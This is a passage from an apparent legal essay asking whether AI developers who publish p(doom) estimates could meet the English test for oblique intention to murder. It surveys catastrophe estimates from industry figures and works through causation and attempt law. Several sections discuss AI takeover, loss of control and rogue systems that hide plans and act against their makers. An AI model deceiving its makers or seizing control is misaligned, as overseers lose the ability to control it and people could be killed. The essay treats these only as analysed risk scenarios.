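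All three judges allowed the operation, but they disagreed about intention. Lord Justice Ward treated *Woollin* as defining intention. He reasoned that the surgeons knew Mary's death was virtually certain, so in law they would intend to kill her, however unpleasant it was to say that about doctors trying to save a child. He held that the killing would still be lawful because Mary was draining Jodie's life away, which made the operation resemble self-defence.

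Lord Justice Brooke agreed that the surgeons would have the intention required for murder. He rejected the doctrine of double effect, which can excuse a foreseen harm that is a side effect of doing good, because the operation would not benefit Mary. He relied on necessity instead, and set three conditions for it: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the harm done must not be disproportionate to the harm avoided.

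Lord Justice Robert Walker also thought the operation justified, but disagreed about intention. In his conclusion, reproduced in e-lawresources' *Re A (conjoined twins)*, he accepted that the surgeons would foresee Mary's death as inevitable but denied that it would be "the purpose or intention of the surgery". He thought *Woollin* did not cover someone who pursues a good purpose that they can achieve only with a bad consequence. The father in *Woollin* had no such purpose when he threw his son.

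Surgeons separated the twins that November. Mary died and Jodie survived.

Ward and Brooke's reasoning is more attractive than Walker's, although *Matthews*, a later criminal appeal, gives juries more freedom than Ward and Brooke did. They accepted that the surgeons would be killing Mary knowingly, and they set out conditions that made this particular killing permissible. Other people can examine those conditions and test them against new cases. Walker's approach to intention reaches a humane result here, but taken alone it has no obvious limit, because many people do terrible things for purposes they sincerely think are good.

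### Proposals for a statutory definition

Parliament could settle the dispute, and the Law Commission proposed wording in 2006. The Commission first defined direct intention, under which a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. Where the judge believed that justice might otherwise not be done, the judge would also direct the jury that intention "may be found" if the defendant believed that their action was virtually certain to bring the result about.

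The word "may" preserves the reading that foresight is only evidence of intention. The text also appears to drop the objective limb, since it mentions only what the defendant thought. If a developer overestimated a moderate danger and the system then killed people, the developer could therefore be guilty of murder on foresight alone, which *Woollin* does not allow.

Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, academics quoted in the Law Commission's call for evidence, objected that the proposal did not identify when a jury should decline to find intention. Ashworth added that it left unclear whether foresight of virtual certainty was a type of intention or a separate kind of fault. Tadros would have defined intention narrowly, as in ordinary speech, and then listed other states of mind that are also enough for murder. Under his scheme nobody would have to say that the surgeons intended Mary's death,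 but Parliament would still have to decide whether knowingly causing it was enough for murder. The Commission had defended the jury's discretion in 2006 as "the price of avoiding complexity", which is a reasonable defence of leaving some cases open but does not help a juror decide them.

The government did not enact the 2006 proposals on homicide offences, and England still has no statutory definition of intention for murder. In 2025 the Law Commission asked for evidence on whether such a definition is needed and what it should contain, without taking a position. In 2026 it consulted on 23 questions, none about how to define intention, although it did propose wording for each type of manslaughter.

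This omission is surprising because the proposal to split murder into two degrees would make the definition matter more. If *Woollin* carried over unchanged, someone who foresaw death as virtually certain could face the mandatory life sentence for first-degree murder, while a life sentence would be discretionary for someone who foresaw only serious injury as virtually certain.

### The developer who wants to cure disease

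Suppose a developer is certain that her next system will kill everyone, but says her aim is to cure disease. If she expects the deaths to come first, her story is hard to believe, because nobody would be left to cure. A jury might reasonably conclude that she was never certain, in which case the subjective limb fails and neither reading matters. Suppose instead that she expects the system to cure most diseases within two years and kill everyone within twenty. Both predictions come true, and the prosecution can prove causation and everything else that murder requires.

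On the definition reading, a jury that is sure of these facts has found an intention to kill. Her wish to cure disease is her motive, and the only remaining question is whether she has a defence. Necessity is the obvious candidate, but she would almost certainly fail Brooke's test of proportion. Eighteen years of better health do not outweigh the death of everyone alive, including all the people who were never ill. (Whether good reasons can make it reasonable to run a smaller risk is a separate question, which belongs to recklessness.)

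On the evidence reading, the judge would tell the jurors that they may, but need not, find intention. Having already settled what the developer wanted and knew, they would have to decide whether a person who knowingly kills everyone to cure disease should count as having intended the deaths. The law gives them no criterion for deciding this.

The medical cases don't help the developer much. Mary was going to die within months whatever the surgeons did, and without surgery Jodie would have died with her. The doctors who gave painkillers were treating people who were already dying, and the patients whose lives the drugs might shorten were the ones who got the relief. The developer's victims are mostly healthy, have not agreed to anything, and would have gone on living if she had done nothing. Her position improves if she is also certain that a rival would have killed everyone a few months later,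 because she is then a little more like Devlin's doctor, whose patient dies on Monday instead of Tuesday. Even so, a jury would probably find that she intended to kill.

Any moral discretion the jurors have can also only help the developer. They may decline to find that she intended a death even if she was certain it would happen. But if she had put the chance at 60%, they could not find oblique intention, however wicked they thought she was.

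## What AI developers have said about the chance of catastrophe

A jury may find oblique intention only if the defendant foresaw death as virtually certain, and nobody who directs the development of leading AI systems seems to have publicly called catastrophe anything close to that likely. The highest estimate from any current head of a leading company is 25%, and several others decline to give a number. The people who call catastrophe nearly certain are critics who want the work to stop.

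Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing published figures directly. It also marks the speakers who build or fund the systems in question, and describes the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty.

### People who direct development

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given similar estimates for years. In July 2023 he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes another interview in which he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". By September 2025 Amodei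 gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well.

Amodei gave the 25% figure when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then estimated the chance of things going really badly, which is a vaguer outcome. That would surely include a permanent dictatorship that relied on AI, even if most people survived it, so his estimate for extinction could be well below 25%. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

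In October 2024, while raising billions for his own AI company, xAI, Elon Musk gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). In July 2026 an interviewer from The Economist reminded him of the figure and asked if he had changed his mind. He replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The website that hosts the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), still describes him as maintaining the estimate, though only the interviewer mentioned it.

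Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave no figure when he spoke to Axios (2026) in September. He said "we are just sailing in unknown waters", but also that he didn't want to "go too doomer". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was above zero but that he had no p(doom) number. His colleague Lila Ibrahim also said "It's not zero" and called anything beyond that a guess (Royle, 2026). In 2023 Ibrahim, Altman and Amodei all signed a statement that treats the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war.

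Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) adds that he is optimistic overall because he expects people to rally as the danger grows. The two claims are consistent, because the first is about the danger if nobody responds and the second is about what he expects to happen. It is unclear which of the two many p(doom) estimates measure.

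### Safety staff and a board member

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans", which he thought more than 10% likely within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he considered the risk from current models low, but was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems help to build their successors.

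Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, gave no figure but agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. As a board member, he oversees development but does not direct it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The surrounding text suggests that he meant the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He was much more confident that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment.

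In November he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to a Forbes Australia report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He may have become more worried since September, or he may regard 15% as a high risk.

### Outsiders

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. He has also said that his independent impression is above 50%, and that the lower figure takes account of other people's opinions. A court would have trouble deciding which figure is the probability he foresees. The lower one is probably closer, because it is what he believes after considering everything he knows, including that other experts disagree.

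Other outsiders disagree far more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs and so is only partly an outsider, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher figures than the rest.

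| Group | Speaker and role at the time | Date | Figure or words | Event | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directs development | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Directs development | Elon Musk, head of xAI | October 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None stated |
| Directs development | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which now includes xAI | July 2026 | "Not zero" | Risk from AI and robots | None stated |
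| Directs development | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | September 2026 | No figure | "Unknown waters" | None stated |
| Directs development | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Above zero | Doom, undefined | None stated |
| Directs development | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
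| Safety or oversight | Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Safety or oversight | Paul Christiano, board member at the OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Apparently irreversible loss of control | One year and three years |
| Safety or oversight | Paul Christiano, same role | September 2026 | "I expect" | Permanent loss of control; most people could then die | If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment |
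| Safety or oversight | Paul Christiano, same role | November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years |
| Outsider | Geoffrey Hinton, retired from Google | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Three decades |
| Outsider | Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% | Doom, undefined | None stated |
| Outsider | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers | 2025 | "Everyone dies" | Human extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence |

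### Statements that come close to certainty

Only Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares in the table treat extinction as nearly certain, and Yudkowsky and Soares do so only on the condition that someone builds superintelligence. None of the three directs development at a leading company. Among those who do, Legg gave the highest number, an upper figure of 50%, in an interview 15 years ago.

Some of their remarks sound more certain of catastrophe than their numerical estimates. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this puts the chance above 50%, but it was a quip, and he made it before there was any OpenAI system it could apply to.

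Musk's remarks about control are more recent and more serious. In the July 2026 interview, he was asked whether humans would still be in charge in ten years. He thought it unlikely and compared their position to that of chimpanzees. So if any permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe, Musk apparently considers a catastrophe more likely than not. He was not predicting that anybody would die, and he wouldn't call the loss of control a catastrophe himself, because he thinks the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance for all".

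### What a published figure proves

A published estimate is good evidence that the speaker knew of a danger. It is weaker evidence of how likely they thought the danger was, and it also goes out of date. The law asks what a defendant appreciated when they acted, so something Amodei said in September 2025 is only indirect evidence of his beliefs about a model that Anthropic trains a year later. (How much of any figure concerns deaths that the speaker's own work would cause is a further problem.)

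The simplest reading is that developers mean what they say. Amodei's estimates have stayed between 10% and 25% since 2023, as one would expect if he were reporting a settled belief. There is also some evidence that developers are at least as worried in private. When he resigned from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Axios' reporters found much the same in months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies.

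Coxon was probably sincere, since he left two months before his equity would have vested (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). But his sacrifice is much weaker evidence of what his former bosses believe. Even if executives were privately afraid, that would not show that they expect catastrophe, because a 5% chance that everyone dies is enough to frighten most people.

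A second reading is that developers use these numbers to say they don't know how likely catastrophe is. Hinton, who gives such estimates himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess". Jan Leike, while leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put his p(doom) at more than 10% and less than 90%, which rules out very little. Christiano said his numbers express subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that would make them precise or stable.

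The numbers are still informative. Someone who says 15% because they are very unsure still believes that catastrophe is a real possibility, but not that it is virtually certain. They cannot give a court a reliable way to tell 15% from 30%, but that hardly matters for oblique intention, since neither is close to virtual certainty.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives don't quite believe what they say. They distinguish what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they really anticipate, and point to the lack of grief or horror when executives discuss the end of the world. If that suspicion is right, a developer might state a p(doom) without having "appreciated" the danger as the *Woollin* direction requires. Still, a calm manner is weak evidence of disbelief, since surgeons who believe a patient may die on the table also discuss it without visible horror.

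The third reading is that the statements are publicity. Axios reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established companies. The timing of Hubinger's post gives these critics some support, because it appeared weeks before a planned stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

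Publicity can push estimates down as well as up. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes Musk's decision to look on the bright side as one that "conveniently serves his own interests". In the same interview he said that AI could move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that Altman was promoting the opportunities for start-ups four days after his warning about unknown waters. An executive can believe without contradiction that AI is both useful and dangerous, and can choose which to emphasise for a given audience.

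Publicity doesn't fully explain these statements, though. Saying that your company has no plan for controlling its future product is an odd way to advertise it. Legg also gave his estimate in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell to the public, although it may have had investors to impress. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that talk of the end of the world helped some executives raise money in 2015. But a statement that helps a business can still be sincere.

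Anthropic's stock market filing is harder to interpret than an interview. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that 93 of the 335 pages cover risks of all kinds. Executives have strong reasons not to lie in such a document, and those who sign it can hardly say later that the possibility never occurred to them. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave out unlikely ones, and saying that AI "could" pose these risks would be accurate even if the chance were 1%.

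### Evidence that would separate the readings

Internal documents would be the best evidence of what executives believe, especially documents in which the writer had to make a decision and had nobody to impress. If an executive who says 25% on stage writes 2% to a colleague who is deciding whether to train the next model, the public figure is probably publicity. If the private figure is 60%, Coxon is right that executives soften their language.

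Spending on safety is harder to interpret. Someone who fears catastrophe and thinks research can prevent it should be willing to spend a lot on that research. But a company might also fund safety work for its reputation, and a pessimist might spend little because they think nothing will help. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has cautioned investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. Continuing to fund safety work when it clearly loses the company customers would be better evidence of belief than the size of the budget.

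Conduct is evidence of a belief when it requires sacrifice and a person without the belief would have acted differently. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview with CBS News (2026). Calling for everyone to slow down requires little sacrifice from the speaker, whereas delaying a profitable model while rivals release theirs would require a great deal. Altman has predicted that safety progress will set OpenAI's pace from now on, and people can check that prediction against the company's releases.

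Continuing to build AI doesn't show that a developer's stated fear is insincere. A developer who thinks that catastrophe is 25% likely, and would be 30% likely if she quit, has a reason to continue. A developer who privately thinks the chance is 1% also has one.

### Why developers say they continue

Amodei's main explanation is that somebody has to build the technology well. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that Anthropic's founders expected AI to be so significant that "we really needed to do a good job of building it". He also stressed that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control. In their letter in the stock market filing, the founders describe the company's purpose as helping the world get AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Whether these reasons justify the risk is a question about recklessness.

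Musk says he helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had more or less a monopoly on AI. He says this sped up AI development, which he hadn't intended. He now thinks that nobody can stop it, so one can either be sad about it or "join the club". In 2025 he said that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He also said in July 2026 that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is so good.

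Altman told Axios that AI had so far gone better than people expected, and that the challenge gets harder as models improve, but the tools for meeting it improve too. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some researchers say that China will build the technology first if they don't. Marks, speaking for himself, said commercial pressure is one reason companies keep going.

A few people question whether extinction would be so bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked an audience to consider whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone, and has called it arrogant to think that humanity should last forever. Most developers who discuss the danger say they want to avoid it. Christiano says he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board because the company could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", although he doesn't think the AI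 industry is currently on track to make the risk acceptable.

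## From a published probability to foresight of a death one causes

A p(doom) is a forecast about the world, but the legal test concerns deaths that will result from the defendant's own act. To infer her own foresight from her published figure, a developer has to exclude the futures in which AI kills nobody and those in which someone else causes the deaths. A typical 25% may then fall to only a few percentage points. Before anyone has died, the obvious charge is attempted murder, which has its own requirements.

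### Outcomes in which nobody is killed

Forecasters count different things as doom. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper on the risk from AI, distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction, in which no human life remains;
- near-extinction, in which the human population falls drastically over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices;
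- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

They count the first three as humanity failing to survive, but not mere loss of control. A homicide lawyer would divide the list differently. Loss of control and loss of autonomy are not homicides unless somebody dies. Near-extinction may not be one either, because a population can shrink over thousands of years if people have few children. Even extinction could happen without a killing, if the last humans lived out their lives and left the planet to AI. The CPS lists among the elements of murder that the victim was a human being, born alive, so people who never come into existence cannot be victims.

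Someone who builds AI because he wants it to replace humanity directly intends the replacement. But he intends to kill only if he wants the replacement to happen by killing, or if a jury finds that he intended deaths he knew were virtually certain.

However, some takeovers that fall well short of extinction would count as homicide. A single death is enough for murder, so an AI coup that killed a few thousand people would qualify. The required intent can be to cause really serious harm rather than death, and the Law Commission notes that such harm can be psychiatric. Suppose a developer is certain that life under AI rule will make people severely mentally ill, and some of them kill themselves. According to the CPS guidance, suicide does not necessarily break the chain of causation if the psychiatric injury was an operating and significant cause of the death. A takeover in which no machine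 physically hurts anybody could therefore still lead to a murder charge, though it would be difficult to prove.

### What goes into the number

Cappelen and his colleagues also offer a way to take a p(doom) apart. They describe four "survival stories", each of which would be enough to save humanity:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
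- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. P(doom) is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. One of the paper's imagined forecasters, who has most faith in alignment, gives the four stories a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of succeeding. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%, which is close to the 25% estimated by the developer in this discussion.

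Very little of that calculation concerns any particular person's conduct. The failures of the first two stories are facts about science and world politics. The other two failures concern AI systems, but the forecaster has not said whose systems. Cappelen and colleagues also use a time frame of a few thousand years, so their p(doom) includes catastrophes from systems built long after today's developers are dead. Most developers probably have a much shorter period in mind, but they seldom state it, so a court would have to ask.

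The calculation also shows that it would be unusual to reach near certainty this way. A pessimist who gives each story only a 5% chance has a p(doom) of about 81%, because any one story coming true is enough for survival. To reach 99%, she would have to give each story about a 0.25% chance. The calculation assumes there are no other ways to survive, and any others would lower p(doom).

One adjustment raises the estimate instead of lowering it. The 21.6% includes futures in which nobody ever builds an extremely powerful system. If the first two stories have already failed, the same forecaster's estimate rises to 30%. A developer whose p(doom) also includes futures without such a system may therefore think the technology is more dangerous than her figure suggests.

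### Would the deaths have happened anyway?

An act is a factual cause of a death if, without it, the victim would not have died as and when they did. Elliott lists *R v White* (1910) as a leading case on this. White put poison in his mother's drink, but she died of heart failure unrelated to the poison. He was guilty of attempted murder, not murder.

A death has many factual causes, and the person who taught the developer calculus may be one of them. Legal causation is narrower, because the act must be a substantial cause of the death and no later event may break the chain of causation. Both requirements apply in addition to the mental element, so a developer might be certain that people will die and still not legally cause their deaths.

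Developers often say that someone else would build the technology if they did not. This mostly fails as a claim about causation, whether or not it is a good reason to take part.

Every killer only brings forward a death that would have come eventually. At the trial of Dr Adams, Devlin told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks or months was just as much murder as cutting it short by years. Suppose a developer's system kills everyone in 2030, and a rival's system would have done the same in 2031. The developer has caused the deaths in 2030, and each victim has lost a year. The rival's system doesn't excuse her, just as a man who shoots a patient with a year to live isn't excused because the patient was already dying.

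The claim works better if the deaths would have happened at the same moment without her. That is hard to believe if a rival company would have caused them, but quite plausible if a colleague would have. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, describe an engineer who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone but that her own actions hardly affect the odds. If she resigned, a colleague might take over her work and the company might release the same system on the same day, in which case nobody would have died any earlier because of her. The head of the company can't say this so easily, since he could cancel the release.

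The engineer might still be liable as an accomplice, because a person who intentionally assists a murder can be guilty of it. But according to the Law Commission's summary, an accomplice must intend the main offender to commit the offence with the state of mind that it requires. The engineer could therefore be an accomplice to murder only if someone else at the company committed murder. If everybody there foresees only a modest chance of disaster, the engineer would not be liable as an accomplice to murder.

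What would have happened otherwise matters more when the developer is accused of failing to do something. Rasiah (2024), in *Causation in homicide*, discusses Ceon Broughton, whose girlfriend died after taking illegal drugs he had given her. According to the medical evidence, she would have had a 90% chance of surviving with medical attention. In 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for gross negligence manslaughter, because a 90% chance was not enough to prove that his failure to get help was a significant cause of her death. A prosecutor who blamed a developer only for omitting a safeguard would face the same problem if the safeguard had a 90% chance of working. The prosecutor would do better to focus on the decision to release the system, which is an act.

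### Choices made by other people and by the AI

A free and informed choice by another adult usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter. The CPS explains that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide how to act, and that the man who died had chosen to inject himself.

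This excludes many of the catastrophes counted in the developer's probability. Cappelen and his colleagues name misuse by terrorists and AI that goes rogue as two of the most prominent routes to disaster. If a terrorist uses her company's model to make a virus, he knows what he is doing and chooses to do it, so under *Kennedy* he has probably caused the deaths and she has not. Someone who deliberately helped him would be an accomplice. The same reasoning applies if her success provokes a rival into building something more dangerous. She may have contributed to a race, and may deserve blame for it, but the rival's directors chose to build the more dangerous system.

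A person can remain a cause of a death that results from someone else's choice if that choice was made under enough pressure. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man held a girl in front of him as a shield and fired at police officers, who shot back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter because the officers were reacting to his attack. If a developer's system went out of control and a government hurriedly switched on a dangerous system of its own to stop it, the developer might also remain a cause of the deaths that followed.

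It is less clear whether an AI's own decision to kill would break the chain of causation. The rogue systems people worry about would make plans, hide them and carry them out against their makers' wishes. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law for practising lawyers, describes generative AI as blurring the line between a tool and a seemingly independent actor. One could argue that a system able to outwit all of humanity is at least as autonomous as a man with a syringe, so its decision should break the chain for the same reason his did.

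This argument is probably wrong under English law. The rule in *Kennedy* is based on adults' freedom to run their own lives and their responsibility for what they do, and no court can hold an AI system responsible for anything. The argument would also protect developers most when they built the most independent and least controllable systems.

Dangerous animals are a better comparison. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case, two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of a block of flats. The dogs had got out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before. The owner had not told them to attack anybody, but a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. According to Just Security, the appeal was about what she had to know, and the dogs' independence did not excuse her. The case is no guide to oblique intention, because in California a person can commit murder by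 knowingly endangering life.

An AI system's independence is more useful to the developer as evidence about her state of mind. Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of these systems may shield their makers, because prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge or intent. A developer who has published a p(doom) can hardly claim that she never considered disaster, but she can say that nobody knows what the system will do, which makes it difficult to be virtually certain how it will behave.

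### Working out the developer's own figure

Suppose the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks 60% of catastrophes would involve mass death, and that 40% of those would start with a system from her company, with no free choice by a terrorist or anyone else between the system and the deaths. Her figure for mass death is 25% × 60%, or 15%, and her figure for mass death caused by her company is 15% × 40%, or 6%.

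So someone who tells an interviewer "25%" may foresee a 6% chance that her company will kill people on a massive scale. That is still appalling, since it is about the chance of tossing four heads in a row and most of humanity is at stake. But it means she is 94% confident that her company will not do this.

Other beliefs would give a higher figure:

| What the developer believes | Catastrophe | Share with mass death | Share of those that her company causes | Result |
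|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 25% | 60% | 40% | 6% |
| In a further 20% of mass deaths, her system and a rival's are both substantial causes | 25% | 60% | 60% | 9% |
| AI can take control only by killing people | 25% | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Her company is far ahead, and the first superintelligence will decide what happens | 25% | 60% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Both of the last two | 25% | 100% | 90% | 22.5% |
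| Catastrophe is nearly certain, but the shares are as in the starting case | 99% | 60% | 40% | About 24% |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain, always kills, and will almost certainly come from her company | 99% | 100% | 99% | About 98% |

The second row reflects the rule that an act need only be a substantial cause. Two companies can both have caused the same deaths, so the companies' shares may add up to more than 100%.

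An executive who tells investors that their company will reach superintelligence years before anyone else implies that, if the first superintelligence kills people, their company will probably have built it. This makes it harder for the executive to deny having foreseen that they would cause those deaths. An executive at a company in fifth place can more easily deny this, even if her p(doom) is higher, because she can say she expected another company to build the first superintelligence.

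The shares can only reduce the original figure, so someone who starts at 25% cannot get above 25% by this method, however violent she expects a takeover to be and however far ahead she thinks her company is. To get close to certainty, she must be nearly certain of all three things, as in the last row. The only way around this limit is to ask what she expects if her company succeeds in building superintelligence. That forecast could be far worse than her overall one and needs separate treatment.

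For most developers, even 6% overstates the risk from a particular act. The figure covers every system the company might build, whereas a charge would concern a particular decision, such as the release of one model. (How the risks from many systems add up is a separate question.) The figure is also for the company as a whole, and one employee's work may not be a substantial cause of what the company does.

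The percentages are invented, and few developers have published anything like the figures in the second and third columns. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove those figures from other evidence, such as internal forecasts about which company will be first. It would be a mistake to assume instead that every catastrophe is lethal and that every lethal catastrophe is the defendant's fault.

### Before anyone has died

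If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to hold a trial, so a court could deal with human extinction only in advance or after an attempt that left survivors. Delay would not otherwise be an obstacle, since people can face a murder charge many years after the act. The CPS needs the Attorney General's consent if the fatal injury came more than three years before the death, but that period starts with the injury, not with the release of the system that caused it.

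Under section 1(1) of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The Law Commission says that the defendant need not have taken the last step, but must have moved beyond planning and preparation into carrying out the crime. Raising money, hiring researchers and ordering chips would surely be preparation. Whether later steps go beyond preparation depends on when the developer expects the danger to begin. If she believes that the system will escape and start killing while it is still in training, starting the training run could be enough. If she expects it to be harmless until the company connects it to the outside world, the attempt seems to begin with the release rather than the training.

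Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and whether oblique intention is enough has long been disputed. In ordinary speech, people attempt only what they are trying to do. Duff points out in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* that someone who merely foresees a death as a side effect is not, in this sense, attempting to kill anyone. He thinks the law should follow ordinary usage here and require direct intention. The Law Commission once took a similar view, wanting attempts to require an "actual intent", though its 1989 draft code would have included people who knew that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events. On Duff's view, a developer who doesn't want anyone to die could never be guilty of attempted murder, even if she were certain that people would die.

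The courts have been less strict. In *R v Walker and Hayles* (1990), which Hall lists among the cases on foresight that followed *Moloney*, two men threw another man from a third-floor balcony, and he survived. The judge told the jury that they could infer an intention to kill if there was a very high degree of probability that the man would die and the defendants knew it. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions for attempted murder, although it would have preferred the judge to speak of virtual certainty. The court thus accepted that foresight can support a finding of intent in an attempt. The phrase "a very high degree of probability" is harder to rely on since *Woollin*, because it would be odd to let a jury find an intention to kill more easily when the victim has survived.

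The objective limb of the *Woollin* test causes a further difficulty, because it requires death to have been virtually certain, and in an attempt nobody has died. The prosecution can sometimes still prove it. If a man survives a fall that would have killed almost anyone, an expert can explain to the jury how unlikely his survival was. No expert could do the same for an AI system that its makers have built but never released, when specialists' estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to almost 100%. If the prosecution had to prove the objective limb in such a case, it would almost certainly fail.

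The objective limb may not have to be met for attempted murder. As Duff explains, the 1981 Act judges defendants on the facts as they believed them to be. A man who processes a powder in order to make cocaine is guilty of an attempt even if the powder could never have yielded any. By the same logic, a developer who releases a harmless system in the sincere belief that it will certainly kill everyone should be judged as though it would. She could therefore be guilty of attempted murder because of what she believed. Yet if the same system had killed somebody through a freak accident, she could not have been convicted of murder on foresight alone, because the objective limb would not have been met.

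The Law Commission's 2026 plan provisionally proposes to keep the main features of this law. Attempted murder would require an intention to kill and a more than merely preparatory act. The offence would cover attempts at first-degree murder but not second-degree murder. Someone who tried to cause serious injury without killing would face the existing offences of causing, or attempting to cause, grievous bodily harm with intent. The proposal does not settle whether a jury may find the intention to kill from foresight, or what happens to the objective limb.

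Recklessness is not enough for attempted murder, and this matters more to real developers than any of these puzzles. Duff imagines two people who each throw rubbish off a roof, knowing that somebody might be walking below. One injures a passer-by and is guilty of wounding, while the other, who was just as careless, hits nobody and is not guilty even of an attempt. Duff also notes that if Mrs Hyam's fire had killed no one, she would not have been guilty of attempted murder in England, though she might have been in Scotland, where sufficiently wicked recklessness was enough. A developer who foresees a 6% chance of killing most of humanity is in the same position as the people on the roof. If nobody has died, she is not guilty of attempted murder, however unreasonable it was to take that chance.

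## How high a probability counts as virtual certainty

No English court has put a percentage on virtual certainty. The nearest equivalents elsewhere suggest a figure in the high nineties, far above the imagined developer's 25%. But experiments suggest that ordinary people apply such phrases more loosely than lawyers do, so a jury might find intention at a probability that a judge would consider much too low.

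### Why English judges give no figure

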